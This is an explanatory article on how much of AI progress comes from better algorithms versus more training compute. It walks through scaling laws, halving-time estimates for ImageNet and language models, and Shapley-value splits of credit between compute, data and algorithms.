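# How much of AI progress comes from better algorithms and how much from more compute

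## What it means to divide progress between algorithms and compute

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer tunes using examples. These systems have improved greatly since about 2012. Over that time, developers used far more computation to train each system, and researchers found better ways to train, so the same amount of computation produced better results. The second change is called algorithmic progress, meaning a fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. The name is a little misleading, because the measurements usually include the effects of better training data as well as better model designs and training procedures. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, prefers the term "software progress" in *The least understood driver of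 AI progress* (2026).

People who try to divide the credit nearly always measure a better algorithm by how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement without it. That estimate depends on assumptions, and much of the disagreement over the answer is about those assumptions.

### Training compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. AlexNet, the University of Toronto image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, took about 4.7×10^17 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3.1×10^23 in 2020, and GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 in 2023. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took around 5×10^26, roughly a billion times as much as AlexNet. Epoch AI lists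 it as the largest known training run.

Training compute is usually said to grow about 4× a year. This figure comes from work such as Sevilla and Roldán (2024) at Epoch AI, who fitted a trend to notable models released between 2010 and May 2024 and found growth of 4.1× a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. A model counted as notable if it had a highly cited paper, a record on a recognised benchmark, historical importance or many users. For models that ranked among the ten largest at their release, growth was 5.3× a year over the whole period but slowed to about 4.2× after 2018. These figures depend on which models are included, and putting two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, back into the data lowers the post-2018 rate to 3.3×.

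The latest estimate of growth in training compute is somewhat higher for frontier language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, puts it at 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×), or a doubling every 5.2 months. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. The cost of training has risen about 3.5× a year, while the computing performance that a dollar buys has risen by about half each year since 2023.

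### Loss and scaling laws

Performance must also be measured, and the standard measure for language models is loss. A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over a long text that the model has not seen. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

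Loss falls in a regular way as models grow, regular enough that a formula fitted to small, cheap training runs can predict the result of a large one. Such a formula is a scaling law. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models in 2022, and it carries the name of the model they went on to build, Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain for a model of any size with any amount of data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the other two terms capture the error from having a finite model and a finite dataset. A and B set how large those errors are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they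 shrink as N and D grow.

As a rule of thumb, training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. With a fixed compute budget, a bigger model must therefore be trained on less data, and the scaling law can be used to find the best combination.

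Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, correct the original constants and give the values now worth using: E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37. They lacked the raw results, so they recovered 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied training a model on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann's group had trained Chinchilla itself on 20, and the new fit agreed with that figure. The original team confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The most used formula in the field therefore had wrong constants for two years, which is a reason for caution when extrapolating a fitted curve a long way.

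Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, so C is about 5.9×10^23 FLOP. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. With the same ratio of tokens to parameters, it predicts 2.05 for a tenth of the compute and 1.92 for ten times the compute. Every tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above E, so each increase reduces the loss by less than the one before. The loss above E is proportional to C raised to a power of about −0.18, which is called the scaling exponent.

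The formula is a simplification, and people still amend it. It treats every token as new to the model, but developers short of text often train on the same data several times. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) tries to account for this repetition. The formula also keeps model size and data in separate terms, and *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports evidence that the two interact. The more important limitation here is that all five constants apply to one method of training on one kind of data, so a new architecture or a cleaner dataset needs new constants.

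### What a better method is worth

Ho uses a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, where each step is a tenfold increase, and performance on the vertical axis. An existing method traces a rising line. A better method reaches each level of performance with less compute, so its line lies to the left of the old one. The vertical gap between the lines shows how much better a model gets at the same compute budget, and the horizontal gap shows how much compute the better method saves at the same performance.

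The horizontal gap is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one at a given level of performance. If the old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 2.5×10^23, the gain is 4×. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare techniques that improve a model after its main training on a common scale. They searched published results for cases where a smaller model with the technique beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain, because the larger model still performed worse.

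Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over some chosen older method. A developer who spends 10^24 FLOP using the 4× better method has an effective compute of 4×10^24, measured in the old method's FLOP. Effective compute therefore describes a hypothetical training run with the old method. The idea is older than the term "compute-equivalent gain". Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, asked what it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018, using more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

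This is simplest if the two lines on the graph are parallel. The horizontal gap is then the same everywhere, so a single number, such as 4×, describes the method's gain at every scale. If the new line is steeper, the gap widens to the right, and the same method might be worth 2× in a university lab and 50× at a large company.

The scaling exponent decides which case applies. Suppose that, above the irreducible loss, the old method's loss falls as K/C^γ and the new method's as K′/C^γ′, where K and K′ are constants. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Setting the two losses equal and solving gives

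f(C) = (K/K′)^(1/γ′) × C^(1 − γ/γ′)

The gain is constant when the exponents are equal, because the last factor is then 1, but otherwise it depends on C. For example, if the old exponent were 0.10 and the new one 0.125, invented values that would look like nearly the same slope on most charts, the gain would grow as C^0.2. A method worth 5× at one scale would then be worth about 20× at a thousand times the compute. A single multiplier is f at one value of C, and quoting it without that value may omit important information. Whether real innovations behave this way is an empirical question, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that a few very important ones do.

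### From halving times to yearly factors

Studies of algorithmic progress often report a halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed performance to fall by half. Equivalently, effective compute doubles over that time if physical compute stays the same. A halving time of h months means that effective compute grows by a factor of 2^(12/h) per year, which is 2.83× for eight months and 1.68× for sixteen.

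Those two figures are the headline results for language models, from Ho and colleagues, and for image recognition, from Hernandez and Brown. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) later estimated about nine months for image recognition. The table compares these estimates with the growth of training compute.

| What doubles or halves | Time | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
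| Compute needed for fixed image-recognition accuracy (Hernandez and Brown) | 16 months | 1.68× |
| The same, from a statistical model (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 9 months | 2.5× |
| Compute needed for fixed language-model performance (Ho and colleagues) | 8 months | 2.83× |
| Training compute of frontier language models (Epoch AI) | 5.2 months | 5× |

Large differences in the rate of progress look small when stated as halving times in months. Over ten years, a halving time of 16 months compounds to about 180×, and one of 8 months to about 33,000×. Uncertainty also looks smaller in months. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly rates from 5.3× down to 1.8×. Writers also sometimes convert halving times to yearly rates carelessly. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), cites both image-recognition studies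 for a rate of 3× a year, which is higher than either study found.

### Splitting the credit

Suppose, in round numbers, that training compute grows 4× a year and that better methods make each FLOP three times as effective each year. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12× a year.

The gains from compute and algorithms multiply, so credit can be divided between them by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If compute grows by a factor of 4 each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, together they grow by a factor of 12. A factor of 4 is 2 doublings and a factor of 3 is about 1.58, for a total of 3.58. Compute therefore accounts for 2 of the 3.58 doublings, or 56% of the progress, and algorithms for the other 44%. This split is the same over any length of time as long as the yearly rates hold, while the gap between the raw factors keeps widening. After ten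 years, compute would have grown by a factor of about a million and algorithmic efficiency by about 59,000.

The shares are only as reliable as the growth rates used to calculate them. Using the newer figure of 5× a year for compute raises compute's share to 59%. The algorithmic rate is much less certain and changes the result more. If compute grows 4× a year, its share is 67% when algorithms improve 2× a year, but only 38% when they improve 10×. The ranking of causes also depends on how they are grouped. Genewein and colleagues split compute growth into better hardware at 1.5× a year and larger investment at 2.5×, then multiply both by 3× for algorithms to get 11.25×, which they round down to 10×. On those numbers, hardware accounts for 17% of progress, investment for 38% and algorithms for 45%, so algorithms rank first, but only because compute is split in two.

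Compute's share of progress was larger in earlier years. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 80% of that rise and algorithms for 20%. They called the estimate speculative and thought 25 was probably too low, partly because their method could not count the breakthroughs that first made a capability possible.

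These percentages divide growth in effective compute. They don't measure how that growth turns into useful abilities, or how much progress either input would produce alone. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) multiply 4.5× for compute by 3× for algorithms, but warn that the two are complementary, so it isn't safe to extrapolate from growth in just one of them over many orders of magnitude.

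That warning matters for forecasts because Epoch AI expects that compute growth at the leading companies could slow within a few years, once they use so much of the world's supply of AI chips that their compute can grow little faster than chip production. If better algorithms still cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 4×10^23 in five years, close to what GPT-3 used, and a legal limit on the size of training runs would restrict capabilities less each year. But if the gains come mostly from methods that help mainly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, a halt in compute growth, whatever its cause, would slow algorithmic progress too.

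## Image recognition on ImageNet, 2012 to 2022

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. The version researchers use as a standard test has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Papers usually report top-1 accuracy (the share of test images for which a network's first guess is right), top-5 accuracy (the share for which the right label is among its five best guesses), or both. Because researchers tested a long series of networks on the same task, ImageNet was convenient for estimating how much compute better methods had saved.

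### Retraining later networks to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown, who were then at OpenAI, used AlexNet's accuracy as a finishing line. They trained AlexNet again from public code and got a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. Then they took 15 later designs and found how many epochs each needed to do at least as well, an epoch being one pass over all the training images. The compute a network needed is

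FLOP per image × images per epoch × number of epochs

The table shows the result for some of the networks. The FLOP figures are for classifying one image. Training on an image takes about three times as many operations for every network, so the difference doesn't affect the comparison.

| Network | Year | Epochs needed | Billion FLOP per image | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
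| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

EfficientNet-B0 needed about 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and half as many operations per image, which gives the headline figure of 44×. That is about five and a half doublings in seven years, from which Hernandez and Brown derived their doubling time of 16 months. Moore's law, which they took as a doubling of hardware efficiency every two years, would have given 11× over the same period. EfficientNet's designers supplied the training details by correspondence.

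The result depends on seemingly minor details. At first, many of the networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, when the standard training schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) by a factor of ten. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cut with a gradual decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by 2–4× without meaningfully changing final accuracy. AlexNet itself reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs and gained only 0.3 points in the remaining 28. If its designers had stopped at epoch 62, the overall gain would have been 30×.

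Hernandez and Brown had only partial evidence about which ideas produced the savings. GoogLeNet, whose designers drew on the idea of leaving out most of the connections between artificial neurons, reduced the compute needed by 4.3× by itself. Shrinking ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy saved 2.1×, so some of the gain came simply from matching the network's size to an easy target. EfficientNet, which came partly from an automated search over designs, saved a further 1.8× over the best ShuffleNet. Hernandez and Brown also credited batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. When they tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalization, it learned nothing, which makes batch normalization's separate contribution hard to measure. They warned that such gains may combine in ways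 that are hard to predict.

### What a fixed accuracy leaves out

The main weakness of this method is that a threshold set at AlexNet's accuracy does not count improvements above it. VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach any accuracy that AlexNet could reach, so by this measure it was worse. But in the same experiments it reached about 87% top-5 accuracy, well above AlexNet's limit. The method also does not capture any algorithmic advantage that appears only with more training than the threshold requires.

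The measurement also starts too late to include the gain from AlexNet itself. Before 2012 no system had reached 79.1%, and an older method might have needed an enormous amount of compute to do so, if it could do so at all. Hernandez and Brown thought that most algorithmic progress might be of this kind. For example, they guessed that scaling up DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. Nobody would run that experiment, so the gain never appears in a table like the one above. Even without such gains, most researchers they talked to found 44× surprisingly high.

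The figures also cover only the compute for one final training run, not the failed attempts and tuning that came before it. This favours EfficientNet, because the 44× leaves out the compute used in the search that helped to produce it. On the other hand, some of the improvements made networks easier to train, and the figures don't count the compute this saved by reducing failed attempts.

FLOP counts also leave out savings from cheaper hardware and from using hardware more efficiently. The compute needed to match ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9% fell by a factor of 10 between ResNet and EfficientNet, but entrants in DAWNBench, a competition to train networks cheaply, cut the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60, in less than a year.

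It was unclear how far the rate applied beyond photographs. For translation from English to French, Hernandez and Brown estimated that the Transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every six months. In Go, AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with an eighth of the compute about a year later. But each estimate compares only two systems, and the Go result came from a single research group. People also widely agreed that progress on all these tasks had been large, so the tasks probably aren't typical.

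### A formula fitted to published results

For *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu collected the published accuracy, date, training compute and number of training images of 124 networks, and looked for a formula that connected them. Because they didn't train any networks themselves, they could use results at many levels of accuracy and compute, including those from networks too expensive to train again.

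Erdil and Besiroglu took at most three networks from any paper and excluded re-implementations of older networks because the reported results seemed unreliable. They also excluded networks found by automated architecture search, which would exclude EfficientNet, the source of the 44× figure. Most papers did not report compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu worked it out from the network's design and the length of training, or from the time spent on graphics processors, often assuming that the processors ran at 30% of their top speed.

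Their formula, without its term for random error, is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Accuracy is top-1. C and D are effective compute and effective data on a logarithmic scale, with compute and images measured in multiples of what AlexNet used. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so each term limits accuracy, and unlimited images can't make up for a shortage of compute, or vice versa. For AlexNet, the year and logarithm terms are all zero, so the predicted accuracy is 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%. The actual figure was about 63%.

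The year terms stand for algorithmic progress. Each year adds 0.159 to C, slightly more than the 0.154 added by multiplying compute by e (about 2.7). These coefficients imply that better methods doubled effective compute about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the formula many times to resampled versions of their data. The average doubling time was 8.95 months, which they report as nine, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 months. That interval means better methods multiplied effective compute by between 1.4 and 8 each year.

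The formula has a single rate of progress for the whole decade because Erdil and Besiroglu assumed one. Their dataset was too small, and too concentrated in later years, to show whether progress sped up or slowed down. The year terms also reflect anything else that changed steadily over time, including the growth of compute. If the main innovations are worth more at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue is true of language models, that growth may explain most of the apparent effect of time. The ImageNet formula can't show this, because it makes a year of progress worth the same multiple of compute for small and large networks.

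### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Suppose researchers move from the methods of 2012 to those of 2022 and also use 1,000 times AlexNet's compute, still with ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Putting these values into the fitted formula gives four predictions, in rounded numbers:

| | AlexNet's compute | 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2012 | 61% | 75% |
| Methods of 2022 | 81% | 85% |

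The total gain is 24 percentage points. If the better methods come first, they add 20 points and the extra compute adds only 4. If the compute comes first, it adds 14 points and the methods add 10. Neither order is more correct than the other. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how a group should divide what its members earn together, is the average of each input's contribution over all possible orders. Methods get (20 + 10)/2 = 15 points and compute gets (4 + 14)/2 = 9, or 62% and 38% of the gain. The two always add up to the total. (The 81% is a prediction for a network with very little compute by the standards of 2022, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the formula may fail far from the data behind it.)

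With images as a third input, there are six orders to average over. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated this average for pairs of well-known networks, and the table gives four of their eleven results. BiT-L and ViT-e are large later networks. ViT-e is a Vision Transformer, which applies the Transformer design to images.

| Change | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change in data |
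| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI's summary of the study attributes about 45% of the progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. These figures fairly describe the change from AlexNet to the largest networks, but the share from algorithms fell over the decade. Algorithms account for most of the early gains, but only a quarter to a third of the gains after ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101, when developers had begun to train on much larger image datasets.

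These are shares of an improvement in accuracy, so they aren't comparable with shares of the growth in effective compute. Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so multiplying effective compute by the same factor adds fewer percentage points when accuracy is already high. To check whether this affected the split, Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation with log-odds, a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The shares changed by only a few percentage points.

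### Saving compute or saving data

A better method can reach the same accuracy with less compute or fewer images. Erdil and Besiroglu found that better methods mostly saved compute. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, compute-saving methods account for 60% of the improvement in accuracy and data-saving methods for 5%. Across all the pairs of models they compared, the compute-saving share was between four and eleven times the data-saving share.

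This seems to conflict with Hernandez and Brown, who found that EfficientNet's biggest advantage was needing 22 times fewer epochs and called this "data efficiency". But they were referring to fewer passes over the same 1.28 million images, which saves compute. Erdil and Besiroglu call a method data-saving if it could do as well with fewer images.

The evidence that better methods did little to increase effective data is weak. The estimated yearly gain in effective data was 38%, but the 95% interval ran from −47% to 134%, so the figures are compatible with no progress or with quite fast progress. The dataset contained little information about the effect of more images. To get stable results, Erdil and Besiroglu had to add assumptions that pulled the coefficients towards zero. Without these, about 5% of the resampled datasets gave unrealistic values for the effect of data.

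### Easy and hard thresholds

Erdil and Besiroglu also used their formula to test the older method. They calculated how quickly the compute needed to reach each of several top-1 accuracy levels would fall.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The estimate changes by a factor of more than ten from top to bottom, which is the basis for their objection that a fixed threshold can give almost any rate. The formula suggests why. With 2012 methods and ImageNet's own images, the data term is 0.86, so no amount of compute can raise accuracy above 86%. As a threshold approaches that limit, the compute that the old methods would need goes to infinity, and any later method that reaches the threshold with little compute looks like an unlimited improvement.

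Nearly all of the change comes in the last row, though. Between 60% and 84% the halving time falls by less than a third. These figures are also predictions from a formula, near the limit of what it can describe. Hernandez and Brown tested a harder threshold with real networks and found that efficiency doubled every 17 months at ResNet-50's accuracy, compared with every 16 months at AlexNet's. So estimates seem reliable enough with a threshold in the middle of the range, but less so close to the best accuracy anyone has reached.

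This makes it harder to explain why one study found 16 months and the other nine. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference partly to AlexNet's low accuracy, which is an easy threshold to reach. But their own formula gives 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, about AlexNet's level, so the choice of threshold can't account for much of the gap.

They also suggest that their method captures improvements in the software that runs networks on graphics processors, which retraining old networks with modern software would miss. This is also doubtful, because faster software carries out the same operations in less time, and both studies count operations. Faster software could matter only for networks whose compute they inferred from processor time. The different selection of networks may have contributed to the gap between the estimates, and so may chance. The interval of 4 to 25 months includes 16, so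 the studies don't contradict each other.

### Use of the estimates since 2022

When OpenAI announced the 44× result in *AI and efficiency*, it promised to keep a public record of the most efficient networks for image recognition and translation, and invited outsiders to submit entries. As of January 2025, the record, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), had not been updated since June 1, 2020.

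No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the rate for image recognition again, and the old figures are still in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cited the 44-fold fall as an example of progress in training methods. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses the nine-month estimate, expressed as 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5×) a year, alongside the same rate for language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of efficiency progress to ask whether AI research could speed itself up. The nine-month figure gets a sixth of the weight, and the other three estimates concern language models.

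## Language models from 2012 to 2023

The commonly quoted eight-month halving time for language models comes from Ho and colleagues, who posted a preprint in March 2024 and published a revised version at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The group, which included Erdil and Besiroglu, fitted a formula with a term for the calendar year to published results, as those two had done for image recognition.

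### A scaling law that includes the date

The results come from about 200 papers. Ho and colleagues looked for language models that researchers had tested on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, or on WikiText-2 or WikiText-103, which consist of Wikipedia articles. These texts are small and old, but researchers have used them for so long that models from 2012 can be compared with models from 2023. Ho and colleagues found more than 400 models, including 25 they tested themselves. About 231 had a known loss, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size. The main analysis uses at most three models from each paper, a limit that excluded about 50 more.

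The formula is the Chinchilla scaling law with two additions and one omission:

L = A/(N × e^(pt))^α + B/(D × e^(qt))^β

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and p and q are the yearly rates at which parameters and data become more productive. If q is 0.7, a training dataset has the same effect as one twice as large a year earlier, because e^0.7 is about 2. The formula leaves out the irreducible loss, E, because the results were too noisy to estimate it. A and B differ between the three test texts, while the exponents and the rates of progress are the same for all three.

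Ho and colleagues chose this formula from about 90 variants using leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted each variant to all the models except one, predicted the loss of that one, and repeated this for every model. The chosen formula accounts for about 91% of the variation in the losses of the left-out models.

It also makes the strong assumptions that a year of progress is worth the same multiple at every scale and to every laboratory. The group tested the assumption about scale, using variants in which the exponents change over time or differ between transformers and other designs. Letting the exponents change over time added almost nothing. But the variant with separate exponents for transformers predicted slightly better than the preferred formula, with a mean squared error of 0.044 against 0.047, so these results don't rule out that the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

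### From coefficients to a yearly rate

The rate of progress is not something the fit produces directly. Multiplying out the data term gives

B/D^β × e^(−βq × t)

The fitting program estimates β from how loss varies with the amount of data, and the product βq from how loss falls over time. Dividing the second number by the first gives q. The same steps give p from the parameter term. These are the values in the preprint by Ho and colleagues:

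| | Parameters | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent (α or β) | 0.068 | 0.040 |
| Yearly coefficient (αp or βq) | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Rate of progress (p or q) | 0.06 | 0.90 |

Training compute is about 6ND, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute, 0.96 a year. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year, and the halving time is ln 2/0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The group also refitted the formula to 100 resampled versions of the data and got a median halving time of 8.4 months.

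Because the calculation divides by a β of only 0.040, a small change in β changes the result a lot. If β were 0.050 and the yearly coefficient stayed the same, the halving time would be 10.7 months.

Nearly all of the measured progress is in the productivity of data. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, noted that this fits the view that better training data drives most progress, but called it weak evidence. The uncertainty intervals are very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters. Across resampled datasets, a higher yearly coefficient for data tends to come with a lower one for parameters, so their combined effect varies less than either alone. The formula also can't separate cleaner data from algorithms that learn more from the same data.

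### Why the published interval is wider

The preprint gave a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The published abstract by Ho and colleagues kept the 8-month estimate but gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. This interval is much wider, although a 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% one.

Between the preprint and the published version, the group rechecked its data and corrected errors, which shortened the median halving time from the preferred formula. It also changed how it pooled results. The preprint pooled the ten best combinations of a formula and a fitting setting, several of which could share the same formula. The published version pools across the different formulas to better represent the uncertainty about which one is right. The table gives halving times in months, with 95% intervals.

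| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Several formulas pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |

Much of the apparent widening arises because the two abstracts report different intervals. The preprint's abstract gives the interval for the preferred formula, while the published abstract gives the interval for the pooled formulas, which was already wide in the preprint. The pooled interval is the better one to quote because nobody knows the right formula.

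Even this range doesn't reflect all the choices that Ho and colleagues had to make. In their main analysis, D is the size of the training dataset, regardless of how many times a model went through it. When they counted every pass instead, the median halving time fell to 3.0 months. Many papers don't report the number of passes, and assuming a single pass for those models gave 1.7 months, with an interval that included no progress. The group had reason to distrust both results, because some papers report hundreds of passes and models learn less from text each time it is repeated. A version that allowed for these diminishing returns and assumed one pass where the number was unreported gave 5.8 months, close to the main estimate.

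Newer models can also use more of the preceding text when they predict a token. The group roughly estimates that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Whether this counts as algorithmic progress is partly a matter of definition.

### The 22,000-fold gain

The study's best-known number, a fall by a factor of about 22,000 in the compute needed for a given loss between 2014 and 2023, is an extrapolation. It comes from a halving time of 7.5 months, which gives 14.4 halvings over the nine years. Rounding the halving time to 8 months would reduce the factor to 11,600. The published 90% interval for the halving time, 1.7 to 22.5 months before rounding, implies a total gain between 28× and 10^19×. Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of the shortest halving times.

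The researchers never saw an efficiency gain of even 10,000× between two models in their dataset. This is partly because very large models weren't trained with early methods, so the dataset has none to compare with small modern models. But some old designs are more efficient than transformers at small scales, and some new techniques do little for small models. The researchers therefore warned against concluding that today's methods would let a tiny model match a huge one built with older methods.

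A cruder check gives slower progress. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the compute that later models needed to reach about the same loss as Megatron-LM, a language model that Nvidia released in 2019. That compute halved every 11.7 months. For the loss of a later model, ALiBi, the halving time was 16.6 months. Both figures fall within the published interval, but each is based on a handful of models, and in the preprint the same kind of check gave halving times from 5.9 to 14.9 months, depending on which model's loss was matched.

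The group also checked whether the pace of progress changed. Progress appeared much faster after the start of 2017 than before, but splitting the data at other dates between 2016 and 2020 showed little difference in pace. The data are too sparse to rule out a modest acceleration.

### Credit for compute, data and algorithms

Ho and colleagues estimate that the physical compute used for training grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. Together with the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, this gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the increase, which they describe as slightly under two-thirds. The million-fold figure is rough, since compute that doubles every six months, the rate they cite, would grow about 260,000-fold in nine years and account for 56% of the increase.

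They also used Shapley values to divide the credit for the fall in perplexity from one model to another. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so a loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20. The table shows some of the published results. An RNN (recurrent neural network) reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, and an LSTM is an RNN designed to retain information for longer. Gopher is a large DeepMind model from 2021.

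| Change | More parameters | More data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher | 62% | 25% | 13% |

The last column covers only gains in data efficiency, because the fitted gains in parameter efficiency were almost always zero. Epoch AI's summary of the analysis attributes 60–95% of progress to compute and data and 5–40% to algorithms. These ranges match the preprint's table. The published version repeats them, although the share for algorithms in the revised table reaches as high as 44%.

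Algorithms account for a much smaller share of progress in comparisons that start from the 2018 transformer. The group found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2018, so it favors the explanation that developers began to increase compute faster around then. The models in these comparisons also had unusually large training runs for their time. Algorithms would account for a larger share in a typical model from the same years, because its developers had scaled up compute less.

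### What the transformer was worth

To estimate the value of the transformer, Ho and colleagues added to the formula a factor that lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same percentage. The best fit was a 5.4% reduction, which gave transformers a compute-equivalent gain over older designs of 9.6× at 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 4.3× to 34.5×) and 8.4× at 10^22 FLOP. The preprint's figure was 7.2×. On a logarithmic scale, 9.6× is 23% of the 22,000-fold total, or about two years of progress.

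A 5% reduction in loss takes that much compute to match only because the fitted exponents are so small, meaning that loss falls slowly as compute grows. Any error in the exponents would therefore make the estimate for the transformer wrong too. Tests with short contexts may also understate the transformer's value, because it makes better use of long contexts than recurrent networks do.

The group separately estimated the effect of one other innovation, the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data. Based on the preprint, Epoch AI estimated that the rule was worth 8 to 16 months of progress. The published version reduces the compute saving to between 1.25× for a model the size of GPT-2 and 1.6× for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. At a halving time of 7.5 months, that is two to five months of progress.

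### Laboratories choose their own compute

One company may have much better methods than another in the same year, and both may be ahead of universities, but the formula treats every laboratory's methods as equally good. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can distort the estimated rate, because laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after learning how good their methods are, for example from small experiments.

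The problem resembles omitted-variable bias in economics. Suppose the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data. Both the methods and the data lower their models' loss, but the fit only accounts for the data. It therefore attributes some of the effect of better methods to data, and the estimated exponent on data is too high.

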